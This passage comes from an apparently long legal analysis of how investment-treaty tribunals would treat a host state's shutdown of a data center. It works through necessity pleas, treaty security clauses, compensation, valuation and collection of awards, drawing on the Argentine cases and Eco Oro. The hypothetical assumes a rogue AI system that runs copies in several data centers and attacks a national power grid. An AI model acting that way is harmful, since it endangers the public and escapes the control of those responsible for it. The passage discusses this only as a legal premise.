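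#### If copies run elsewhere

The operator may argue that closing its site was pointless because the same system was running elsewhere. This argument is strong if the other copies were in the host state and the government let them keep running. Unión Fenosa is the obvious precedent, since a government that can tolerate the system at a guarded domestic site could presumably have posted guards at the foreign-owned one.

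The necessity plea is harder to assess when the system also has copies abroad. If the system needs the computing power of ten data centers to keep attacking the host state's power grid and is running in twelve, closing one would not stop the attack. Closing any three would, so no particular site has to be closed. On a literal reading of "only way", the plea would therefore fail for each of the three sites, even though closing them together would save the grid.

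A tribunal could avoid this result by asking which sites the host state had the power to close. If exactly three of the twelve were in its territory, closing those three was its only option. If it had only one, it would need evidence that other governments were closing theirs at about the same time. Judging a package of measures as a whole, as the LG&E tribunal was willing to do, would help the state here, while testing each measure separately, as the Continental tribunal did under Article XI, would hurt it. But if the state closed its one site knowing that no other government would act, the shutdown protected nothing and the necessity plea should fail.

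### Did the host state help cause the emergency?

The CMS tribunal counted a decade of economic policy against Argentina under the customary rule on contribution. The Unión Fenosa tribunal preferred to look for a contribution close in time to the emergency, reasoning that anyone can trace a crisis back to mistakes a government unknowingly made years earlier. The tribunal was not inclined to hold Egypt's energy policies against the country under this rule, partly because Egypt had not intended the unrest or the gas shortage, but it left the point undecided.

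Egypt's policies damaged its defense anyway. For years the government had subsidized gas for consumers and capped the price it paid to producers, which raised demand and discouraged exploration. The tribunal found that Egypt cut off Damietta because of the resulting shortage, not because of the revolution. A host state could lose the same way if its grid was already short of electricity and the AI emergency gave it a welcome reason to disconnect a large customer.

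How much the state's earlier conduct matters would depend on how closely it was connected with the danger:

| What the host state had done | Would it probably bar the defense? |
|---|---|
| Licensed the data center three years earlier | No. A building permit has little to do with an AI system that a tenant installs later |
| Subsidized the site's electricity | No, unless the money was tied to running this system |
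| Passed no law on advanced AI | Probably not, if few other countries had one |
| Ignored a specific warning about this system a week before day 0 | Probably yes |
| Built the system in a government laboratory and ran it on rented servers | Almost certainly yes |

A state can contribute to its own emergency by failing to act. In the Danube dams case, the International Court of Justice held that Hungary had helped bring about its situation "by act or omission". If a government laboratory built and ran the system, the state's position would be closer to that of Zimbabwe, which had transported settlers to the farms and given them food. The von Pezold tribunal called Zimbabwe one of the "primary instigators" of its own emergency. The laboratory's responsibility would be less clear if it had published a harmless version two years earlier and criminals abroad had since modified it.

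Carelessness just before the emergency is a more sensible test than intent, which Egypt lacked. No government intends a catastrophe on its own territory, so the rule would almost never apply if only deliberate contributions counted.

The Unión Fenosa tribunal held that the state must prove every element of the defense, partly because only the state is likely to know the facts. The LG&E tribunal had instead left the investors to prove that the state had contributed to the emergency. The Unión Fenosa reasoning fits an AI emergency well, because a data center operator cannot search a ministry's internal messages for evidence that officials ignored a warning.

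A state also cannot plead necessity if the obligation itself excludes the plea. This should rarely be an obstacle for the host state, because most BITs contain no such exclusion. The von Pezold tribunal, for example, found none in Zimbabwe's treaties with Germany and Switzerland.

### Hospitals and banks abroad

Under Article 25, the host state cannot invoke necessity if the shutdown seriously impairs an essential interest of the state to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. A shutdown could do this because a data center may serve people outside the host state.

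The host state owes its BIT promises to the operator's home state. If an American company runs the site, and hospitals in the United States and Canada keep patient records there, harm to the American hospitals counts directly. On the literal wording of the test, harm to the Canadian hospitals counts only if the harm is wide enough to concern the whole international community. It seems odd to give two hospitals with the same problem different weight because of the operator's nationality. The ICSID decision in LG&E suggests a broader approach, since the tribunal asked whether Argentina had seriously impaired the rights of any other state.

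That tribunal also relied on the Commission's view that the interest a state sacrifices must be clearly less important than the one it protects. A one-day delay in a foreign bank's payments does not outweigh a threatened national blackout, but the harm might if a hospital network loses access to its only copy of its patients' records for thirty days, particularly if patients die. The host state could reduce this risk by letting hospitals copy their records under supervision, or by keeping one isolated hall running for them.

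Officials may not know who uses the servers, because only the operator has the customer list, and Article 25 makes no exception for that. But an operator that refused to hand over the list on day 0 would have a weak argument if it later complained that the government had overlooked a hospital that used the servers.

Investment tribunals have said little about this condition. Unión Fenosa argued that Spain had an essential interest in receiving the gas, but the tribunal rejected Egypt's defense without ruling on the point. The von Pezold tribunal criticized the Argentine awards for barely analyzing the condition, then analyzed it itself. It found that Zimbabwe had selected farms because their owners were white. It concluded that this impaired an interest of the international community, because every state has an interest in the ban on racial discrimination.

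An operator might make this argument if the state closed only foreign-owned sites. The argument would probably fail, because distinguishing between companies by nationality is not racial discrimination. States often make such distinctions, which are lawful unless a treaty forbids them. The argument would be much stronger if officials had chosen the sites by their owners' ethnic origin.

### Before and after day 30

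Customary necessity excuses a breach only while the emergency lasts, so in the example it covers at most the first US$40 million of lost revenue. The LG&E tribunal applied this limit when it held that Argentina's obligations to the investors resumed on 27 April 2003, the day after its emergency ended.

The boundary is hard to place exactly because a danger can end before anyone knows it has. Suppose engineers delete the last copy on day 30 but need until day 37 to confirm that none remain. A tribunal should probably allow the extra week, which costs the operator about US$9 million, since reopening on day 31 without that confirmation would be reckless. The state would still have to account for the remaining 83 days and nearly US$111 million in losses. Slow replacement of the destroyed servers would justify some of the delay, but only if the state was entitled to destroy them.

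A long delay can also cast doubt on the state's reason for the first thirty days of the shutdown. The Unión Fenosa tribunal relied on the fact that Egypt's cuts began before the revolution and continued after it, which suggested that something else had caused them. If the ministry had been rationing the data center's electricity for a month before day 0 and kept it disconnected until day 120, the operator could likewise argue that something other than the AI emergency had caused the shutdown. The host state would have a stronger defense if it could show that its treatment of the site changed sharply on day 0 and changed back once the danger ended.

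### The same shutdown under a security clause

Most of these conditions are easier to meet if the treaty contains a clause like Article XI. The Continental tribunal considered only alternatives that were reasonably available. It also allowed the state a significant margin of appreciation, meaning some freedom to judge the situation for itself, because "a time of grave crisis is not the time for nice judgments". Closing ten halls when the system might have been in any of them should fall within that margin.

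The state's own part in the emergency would no longer automatically defeat its defense, and Article XI contains no separate condition about other states' interests. Foreign hospitals would matter only indirectly, in weighing the harm the measure did against what it achieved.

Exemptions and a gradual reopening would help the state's defense. The Continental tribunal noted that Argentina's freeze on bank withdrawals had hardly affected the investor's insurance business, because transfers between banks remained possible and insurers soon received special permission to use their money. Argentina also eased the terms for depositors as the economy recovered. A state that shut down a data center could similarly reopen each hall as soon as inspectors clear it. If they clear one of the ten halls every three days, the last one reopens on day 30 and the operator loses about US$22 million instead of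 US$40 million.

Destroying the servers remains a problem even under the clause. On the Continental approach, keeping them switched off and under guard looks like a reasonably available alternative, but on the LG&E approach, the state might be allowed to choose destruction from among several responses.

V. V. Veeder sat on the Continental tribunal and joined its award, the most careful defense of a state's freedom under the treaty clause. He later presided over Unión Fenosa, in which Egypt pleaded only customary necessity, and joined an award that applied the customary rule strictly. The two decisions are easy to reconcile if the clause and the customary rule are different tests, as the Continental tribunal held.

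### Two contrasting shutdowns

Two hypothetical governments face the same proven danger, which ends on day 30 for both. Neither destroys any machines, and both are bound by a treaty with a clause like Article XI.

The first government licensed the site under ordinary rules and had no earlier warning. On day 0 it asks the operator to stop the system, and the operator refuses. The government's engineers cannot tell which halls are affected. They write down why a narrower measure would not work, then cut off every site running the system, whether domestic or foreign. They reopen the halls one at a time by day 30.

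The second government consults nobody and keeps no written record. It cuts off two foreign-owned data centers for 120 days, while a domestic one keeps running the same system. If the operator owns one of the foreign-owned sites, it loses US$160 million in revenue.

These are reasoned predictions of how a tribunal following each approach would decide the operator's case:

| Shutdown | Approach | Predicted result | Best argument against the prediction |
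|---|---|---|---|
| Short, documented, even-handed | CMS | The defense succeeds, narrowly | The CMS tribunal treated years of ordinary policy as a substantial contribution, so light regulation of AI could defeat the plea |
| Short, documented, even-handed | LG&E | The defense succeeds | Argentina acted across the board because it had thousands of contracts to deal with; a government can assess a handful of data centers one by one |
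| Short, documented, even-handed | Continental | The defense succeeds | Cutting only the outside connections might have given equal protection at less cost to the operator |
| Long, foreign sites only | CMS | The defense fails from day 0 | Someone abroad may have controlled the foreign sites, so that the methods used at the domestic one would not have worked there |
| Long, foreign sites only | LG&E | The defense succeeds until day 30, then fails | The tribunal accepted Argentina's measures partly because they applied to everyone |
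| Long, foreign sites only | Continental | The defense fails from day 0 | The state has a margin of appreciation, and Article XI does not expressly prohibit discrimination |

The first CMS prediction is the least certain because, under the strict reading of Article 25, a determined expert with hindsight could probably find some lawful measure the engineers had not tried. But the operator's refusal rules out the most obvious alternative, and if a tribunal rejected the plea on these facts, customary necessity would be of almost no use in an AI emergency.

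The LG&E prediction for the long closure could also be wrong. That tribunal found that Argentina had discriminated against gas distributors but still excused it for the whole crisis, which suggests that unequal treatment need not defeat a necessity defense. However, Argentina had changed the terms of public-utility contracts generally, and had not left a domestic company free to do exactly what it was stopping foreign ones from doing.

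Under the Continental approach, the domestic site matters because it shows that an alternative existed. If inspectors and a restricted connection made the system safe enough to run there, the government could have offered the foreign operators the same terms. The state's argument that Article XI contains no ban on discrimination has some force, because Article XX of GATT, from which the tribunal took its test, opens with a ban on arbitrary discrimination between countries. But the argument helps the state less because the unequal treatment is also evidence that the closure was unnecessary.

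If the treaty had no security clause, the first government would have to rely on customary necessity alone. It could still win, but it would need the operator's refusal, the engineers' notes and a clean record before day 0, and it might lose if any one of these were missing. The second government would be unlikely to succeed under custom. A tribunal that followed Unión Fenosa could reject its plea on the ground alone that the domestic data center was still running.

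## Would the operator be paid, and how much?

The operator in the example lost US$460 million, and a tribunal could award it all or none of that sum. The award depends largely on whether a state with a valid necessity defense must still pay for the damage it did during the emergency. The tribunal would also have to value the losses and consider the operator's own conduct. Even a large award is worth little if the state refuses to pay.

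### Does a successful defense end the duty to pay?

Under Article 27 of the United Nations International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a successful plea of necessity is "without prejudice to" compliance with the obligation once the emergency no longer exists. In the example, the excuse therefore ends on day 30, when the danger ends. The plea is also without prejudice to "the question of compensation for any material loss caused by the ...".

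The words "without prejudice" mean that Article 27 neither creates a duty to compensate nor rules one out. The International Law Commission explained elsewhere in its commentary that states may have to pay for lawful conduct, such as taking property for a public purpose, but only under a separate rule. An operator relying on Article 27 would still have to identify such a rule. The Commission expected the state pleading necessity to agree on any compensation with the other affected states, which does not help a company whose home state does not get involved.

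The CMS tribunal thought that necessity can excuse a state's act without depriving the owner of compensation for the right the state sacrificed, so Argentina would have had to pay even if its plea had succeeded. It also held, in the award published by ICSID, that the crisis affected reparation, so the investor would not necessarily recover everything. There is a good fairness argument for this position. If a government destroys one company's servers to protect a whole country, the taxpayers who benefit can bear the cost more easily than the company can.

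The CMS annulment committee called this part of the award another manifest error of law. It reasoned that Article XI, while it applied, excluded the treaty's substantive promises, so no compensation could be due under them. It also noted that Article 27 leaves the question of compensation open. The error did not change the result, because Argentina's plea had failed anyway.

The LG&E tribunal also considered Article 27 silent on compensation and looked to Article XI instead. In its liability decision, published by ICSID, it held that the investors had to bear their losses during the emergency, and that from 27 April 2003 Argentina had to restore the tariff system or compensate them. The tribunal gave little explanation of why a treaty clause that does not mention compensation should put the loss on the investor. The Continental tribunal and its annulment committee had a better reason, since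 they treated a measure covered by the clause as no breach of the treaty.

### Eco Oro: an exception that did not rule out payment

If the state invoked a treaty exception, the operator would cite Eco Oro v. Colombia. Eco Oro, a Canadian mining company, held a concession for a gold and silver deposit in the Andes. Colombia restricted mining there to protect the Santurbán páramo, a high-altitude wetland that supplies water. Colombia's trade agreement with Canada provides that nothing in it prevents a state from taking measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life, if they are not arbitrary or unjustifiably discriminatory. But the tribunal's majority held that this exception did not remove the obligation to pay compensation, according to IISD's *Majority in Eco Oro v. Colombia finds violation of minimum standard* (2021).

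The majority reasoned that the exception let Colombia keep its environmental measures but did not mention compensation. An annex to the same agreement specified when an environmental measure would not be an indirect expropriation, so the two governments knew how to exclude liability when they wanted to. The majority thought the exception still had a purpose because it stopped a tribunal from ordering Colombia to return the mining rights. The majority also cited Article 27. Canada had told the tribunal that a measure within the exception did not breach the agreement and required no payment.

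Canada's reading is more convincing. Investment tribunals nearly always award money, so an exception that leaves the state owing full compensation protects it very little. IISD's *Eco Oro and the twilight of policy exceptionalism* criticizes the majority for making the clause effectively irrelevant in investment arbitration. Article 27 was also a weak basis for the decision, since it concerns excuses for conduct that would otherwise be wrongful. A host state could also cite Seda, where the tribunal rejected a similar argument about a security clause. The operator would have the best chance under a treaty that, like Canada's with Colombia, expressly excludes liability in one place but not in another.

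#### A breach worth nothing

Eco Oro claimed US$696 million from Colombia and recovered nothing, according to ICSID's *Award on Damages* (2024). The tribunal's majority had found that the measures closing much of the concession to mining were lawful regulation, but that Colombia had breached the treaty through its inconsistent and still unfinished effort to set the wetland's boundary. By Eco Oro's own account, the lawful measures had already made the project economically unviable. The majority concluded that the breach had deprived the company only of the chance to apply for an environmental license for the rest of the concession.

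The tribunal had asked both sides how to value that chance. Eco Oro answered that doing so would be inappropriate and kept claiming the full market value of its project. The majority had no figure for the lost chance and could not estimate how likely a license had been, so it awarded no damages. One arbitrator, Horacio Grigera Naón, dissented. Cambridge International Law Journal's *Eco Oro v Colombia* reports that Eco Oro called the decision "deeply flawed". Colombia had already won another case about the páramos, brought by Red Eagle, according to IISD's *Páramos protection-related case decided in favour of Colombia, this time*.

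A data center operator could make the same mistake. Suppose the power cut on day 0 was lawful and the delay after day 30 was not. The delay cost the operator US$120 million if every customer would otherwise have come back on day 31, but only US$60 million if customers who provided half its income had already left for good because of the lawful cut. The operator should therefore give the tribunal a separate valuation for each breach, even if the one for the delay is disappointingly small.

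### What the Argentine investors recovered

The first five investors to obtain awards over Argentina's economic crisis under the US–Argentina BIT fared very differently.

| Case | Award, before interest | What survived annulment | What became of the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | US$133.2 million | All of it, about 55 percent of the US$243.6 million claimed | Argentina settled in 2013 |
| LG&E | US$50.9 million | All of it, about 21 percent of the US$248 million claimed | An annulment proceeding ended without a ruling |
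| Enron | US$106.2 million | Nothing | A committee annulled the damages in July 2010 |
| Sempra | US$128.3 million | Nothing | A committee annulled the whole award in June 2010 |
| Continental | US$2.8 million | All of it, about 6 percent of the US$46.4 million claimed | Argentina settled in 2013 |

LG&E recovered so little more because of how the tribunal measured its loss than because of the necessity defense. The company's experts had valued its shares at US$268 million in August 2000 and US$20 million in October 2002, and it claimed the difference. The tribunal, whose award ICSID published in July 2007, refused to use the fall in share value because LG&E still owned the shares and their value had recovered. It instead measured the loss as the additional dividends LG&E would have received up to February 2005 if Argentina had kept its promises.

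The tribunal first arrived at US$79.7 million. It then deducted US$28.8 million for the emergency period and added US$6.5 million in interest, for a total of US$57.4 million. The choice of what to measure reduced the claim by about US$168 million, almost six times as much as the necessity defense did.

LG&E also asked for the dividends it would lose in later years. The tribunal considered these too speculative. It also thought LG&E might recover twice if it was compensated for future dividends while still owning the shares that paid them. Argentina would remain liable if it continued the breach after February 2005, but LG&E would have to bring a new claim.

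CMS, like LG&E, still owned its shares, but the CMS tribunal chose the opposite method. It awarded the fall in the shares' market value because it thought the breaches had caused important long-term losses. An operator whose data center is running normally again by day 120 should expect the LG&E method. If the site never reopens, or reopens without its main customers, the operator has a much better argument for the CMS method.

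### Five possible awards in the example

The calculations below use these assumptions:

- The operator would have kept the US$40 million a month after paying its running costs. If the shutdown saved it US$10 million a month in electricity, the real loss would be US$30 million a month.
- The destroyed servers were worth US$300 million on day 0.
- The site returns to full earnings on day 120.
- The figures leave out interest, legal costs and any reduction for the operator's own fault.

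| Outcome | Calculation | Award |
|---|---|---|
| The state is liable for everything | US$160 million in earnings plus US$300 million for the servers | US$460 million |
| Necessity excuses the power cut until day 30 but not the destruction | US$120 million plus US$300 million | US$420 million |
| The tribunal attributes 60 percent of the measure to security, as in Devas | 40 percent of US$460 million | US$184 million |
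| The tribunal follows LG&E | Earnings for days 31–120 only | US$120 million |
| A treaty exception covers the whole measure | No breach | US$0 |

The LG&E figure also assumes the tribunal accepts that destroying the servers was necessary. The Devas figure applies the same percentage to the servers and the earnings, although a tribunal might well find that security explained the destruction better than it explained the long closure. The last figure assumes that the exception still applied between day 30 and day 120, which would be hard for the state to show. If the tribunal followed the 2021 decision in Eco Oro, the operator could still claim compensation under that outcome, but only for losses it could trace to a breach.

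Both sides would probably focus mostly on the servers, which make up 65 percent of the loss. Even if the state's necessity defense succeeds, the operator might still recover the servers' value under a war-losses clause.

The two sides could also use such figures to negotiate. Suppose the operator's lawyers estimate a 10 percent chance of US$460 million, a 50 percent chance of US$120 million and a 40 percent chance of nothing. On average, the claim is worth US$106 million. The operator would have to wait years for any award and pay its lawyers in the meantime, so it might reasonably accept US$80 million now.

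### How would a tribunal value the loss?

Under Article 36 of the Commission's articles, compensation covers "any financially assessable damage including loss of profits insofar as it is established". The article gives tribunals no method for calculating the amount. A United Nations paper on the subject notes criticism that the Commission did not go far enough. Oyarzabal (2026) addressed several open questions about compensation in a July statement.

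For a business with a record of profits, tribunals often use the discounted cash flow method. Experts forecast how much cash the business will produce each year and then reduce the later amounts, because money in the future is uncertain and worth less than money today. The formula is:

value = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

C is the cash expected in each year, n is the number of years and r is the discount rate, which is higher for a riskier business. A business expected to generate US$100 million in cash a year for ten years is worth about US$512 million at a rate of 14.5 percent and about US$449 million at 18 percent.

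Experts calculate a loss by valuing the company under two forecasts, one in which the state keeps its promises and one in which it breaks them, and subtracting the second value from the first. The CMS tribunal did this for the pipeline company's license, which ran until 2027, using a discount rate of 14.5 percent for the first forecast and 18 percent for the second. CMS's expert had used 13.45 percent and more than 40 percent. The much higher second rate made the company look nearly worthless after the breach, which increased the estimated loss.

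The tribunal also corrected the expert's assumption that the crisis would not have reduced demand for gas if Argentina had kept the dollar tariffs. It assumed instead that sales would have fallen by 5 percent in both 2002 and 2003 and by 1 percent in 2004. The crisis therefore reduced the amount Argentina had to pay, even though the tribunal rejected its necessity defense.

#### A site with a dangerous tenant

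The same reasoning would reduce the value of a data center hosting a dangerous AI system. The system would have existed even if the state had not breached the treaty, so a forecast of the site's income without the breach has to account for it. If the system's developer paid US$10 million of the site's US$40 million monthly income, a lawful order to stop the system would have ended those payments anyway, and the operator's loss during the ninety-day delay would be US$90 million instead of US$120 million.

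The danger could also lower the market value of the whole site. Market value is what a willing and well-informed buyer would pay a willing seller. A buyer who knew about the AI system would expect expensive inspections, higher insurance premiums and nervous customers. The operator might object that nobody knew about the danger on the day before the shutdown, so it could not have affected the price. The host state could reply that the CMS tribunal valued the company as of August 2000 but used economic figures from as late as 2004.

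The state should not benefit from a fall in value that it caused unlawfully. If customers left because a minister falsely accused the operator of building the AI system, the tribunal should value the site as if the minister had not made the accusation.

#### Paying twice for the same servers

The operator must also avoid counting a loss twice. A server is valuable mainly because of the income it will produce, so if the operator receives the full market value of its destroyed servers as of day 0, with interest from that day, it should not also receive the income they would have earned afterwards. It could instead claim the cost of replacing the servers and the earnings it lost until the replacements were running. But the host state would want a deduction if the replacements were newer and faster than the machines it destroyed.

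The CMS tribunal made a similar correction when it set a price at which Argentina could buy CMS's remaining shares. It valued them at about US$7.4 million but deducted the US$5.3 million in dividends that CMS had received since the valuation date.

### What if the operator was partly at fault?

Article 39 of the Commission's articles requires a tribunal to take account of willful or negligent conduct by the claimant that contributed to its injury. Tribunals usually do this by deducting a percentage of the damages. In MTD v. Chile (2004), the investors paid for land near Santiago without properly checking whether planning rules allowed their project, and the tribunal made them bear half of the damages. The tribunal in Occidental v. Ecuador (2012) deducted 25 percent because the oil company had transferred rights under its contract without the government's approval. In Copper Mesa v. Ecuador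 (2016), the tribunal deducted 30 percent because people working for the mining company had used violence against local residents.

An operator could face a similar deduction if it had ignored its own engineers' warnings about the AI system or switched off monitoring to save money. A 25 percent reduction would cut an award of US$460 million to US$345 million.

The deduction should apply only to losses that the operator's fault helped cause. Ignoring a warning before day 0 may have contributed to the power cut and the destruction of the servers, but it does not explain why a ministry left the reopening order unsigned for two months. If the operator recovers only the US$120 million for the delay, it can argue that the tribunal should deduct nothing. That argument would fail if the operator caused part of the delay, for instance by refusing to give inspectors its passwords.

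An operator must also take reasonable steps to limit its losses. If it could have spent US$5 million moving some customers to another site and saved US$20 million in earnings, a tribunal may refuse to compensate the net loss of US$15 million it could have avoided. Giving up the investment does not necessarily count against the investor. The Eco Oro tribunal accepted that the company had renounced its concession to limit continuing losses, and did not treat the renunciation as the cause of its loss.

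### Collecting the money

Interest can add a good deal to an award that takes years to obtain. At 5 percent, US$120 million grows to US$150 million in five years with simple interest and about US$153 million with annual compounding. The rate usually matters more than compounding. The CMS and LG&E tribunals both used rates on US Treasury bills, which were far below what a company pays to borrow. An operator that borrowed at 9 percent to replace its servers would not recover its full financing cost at those rates. The Eco Oro tribunal thought the Treasury bill rate was not commercially reasonable, although this did not affect the outcome.

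Legal costs reduce what the investor keeps. CMS and LG&E each had to pay their own lawyers even though they won on liability. If a tribunal likewise leaves the operator to pay its own lawyers, an operator that spends US$10 million on its case and wins US$120 million keeps US$110 million.

The state can delay payment by applying for annulment and asking the committee to suspend enforcement in the meantime. Argentina did both in the CMS case, according to *CMS Gas Transmission Company v. Argentine Republic* (2021). It also complained that the tribunal had not given adequate reasons for its calculation of damages, as the notes to the *Decision of the Ad hoc Committee on the Application for Annulment* (2007) show, but the committee left the sum intact.

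Argentina still did not pay. It argued that investors with ICSID awards had to go through Argentine courts like any other creditor. CMS sold its award to Blue Ridge, an affiliate of Bank of America, which sued in New York. In March 2012 the United States suspended Argentina's trade preferences over unpaid awards, and in August 2013 a US appeals court rejected Argentina's claim of immunity from Blue Ridge's suit. That October, more than twelve years after CMS filed its case, Argentina settled five awards, including those of CMS and Continental, mostly by issuing government bonds. The creditors accepted less than Argentina owed them.

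After a court recognizes an award, the creditor still has to find assets it can seize. The ICSID Convention leaves national rules on immunity from seizure in place, and these usually protect embassies, military equipment and central bank reserves. The creditor therefore has to look for property that the state uses for business, such as rent from a commercial building abroad. A state-owned airline or oil company usually owns its own assets, so the creditor cannot seize them for the state's debt unless it can show that the company and the state are not really separate.

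An operator that still runs a data center in the host state can also accept compensation other than cash. The government might offer lower taxes, cheaper electricity or a longer lease on the site. An operator that plans to stay for twenty years may prefer this to a larger award that it would have to enforce abroad. But it would be relying again on promises from the government that shut it down, so it should insist on a written contract with its own arbitration clause.
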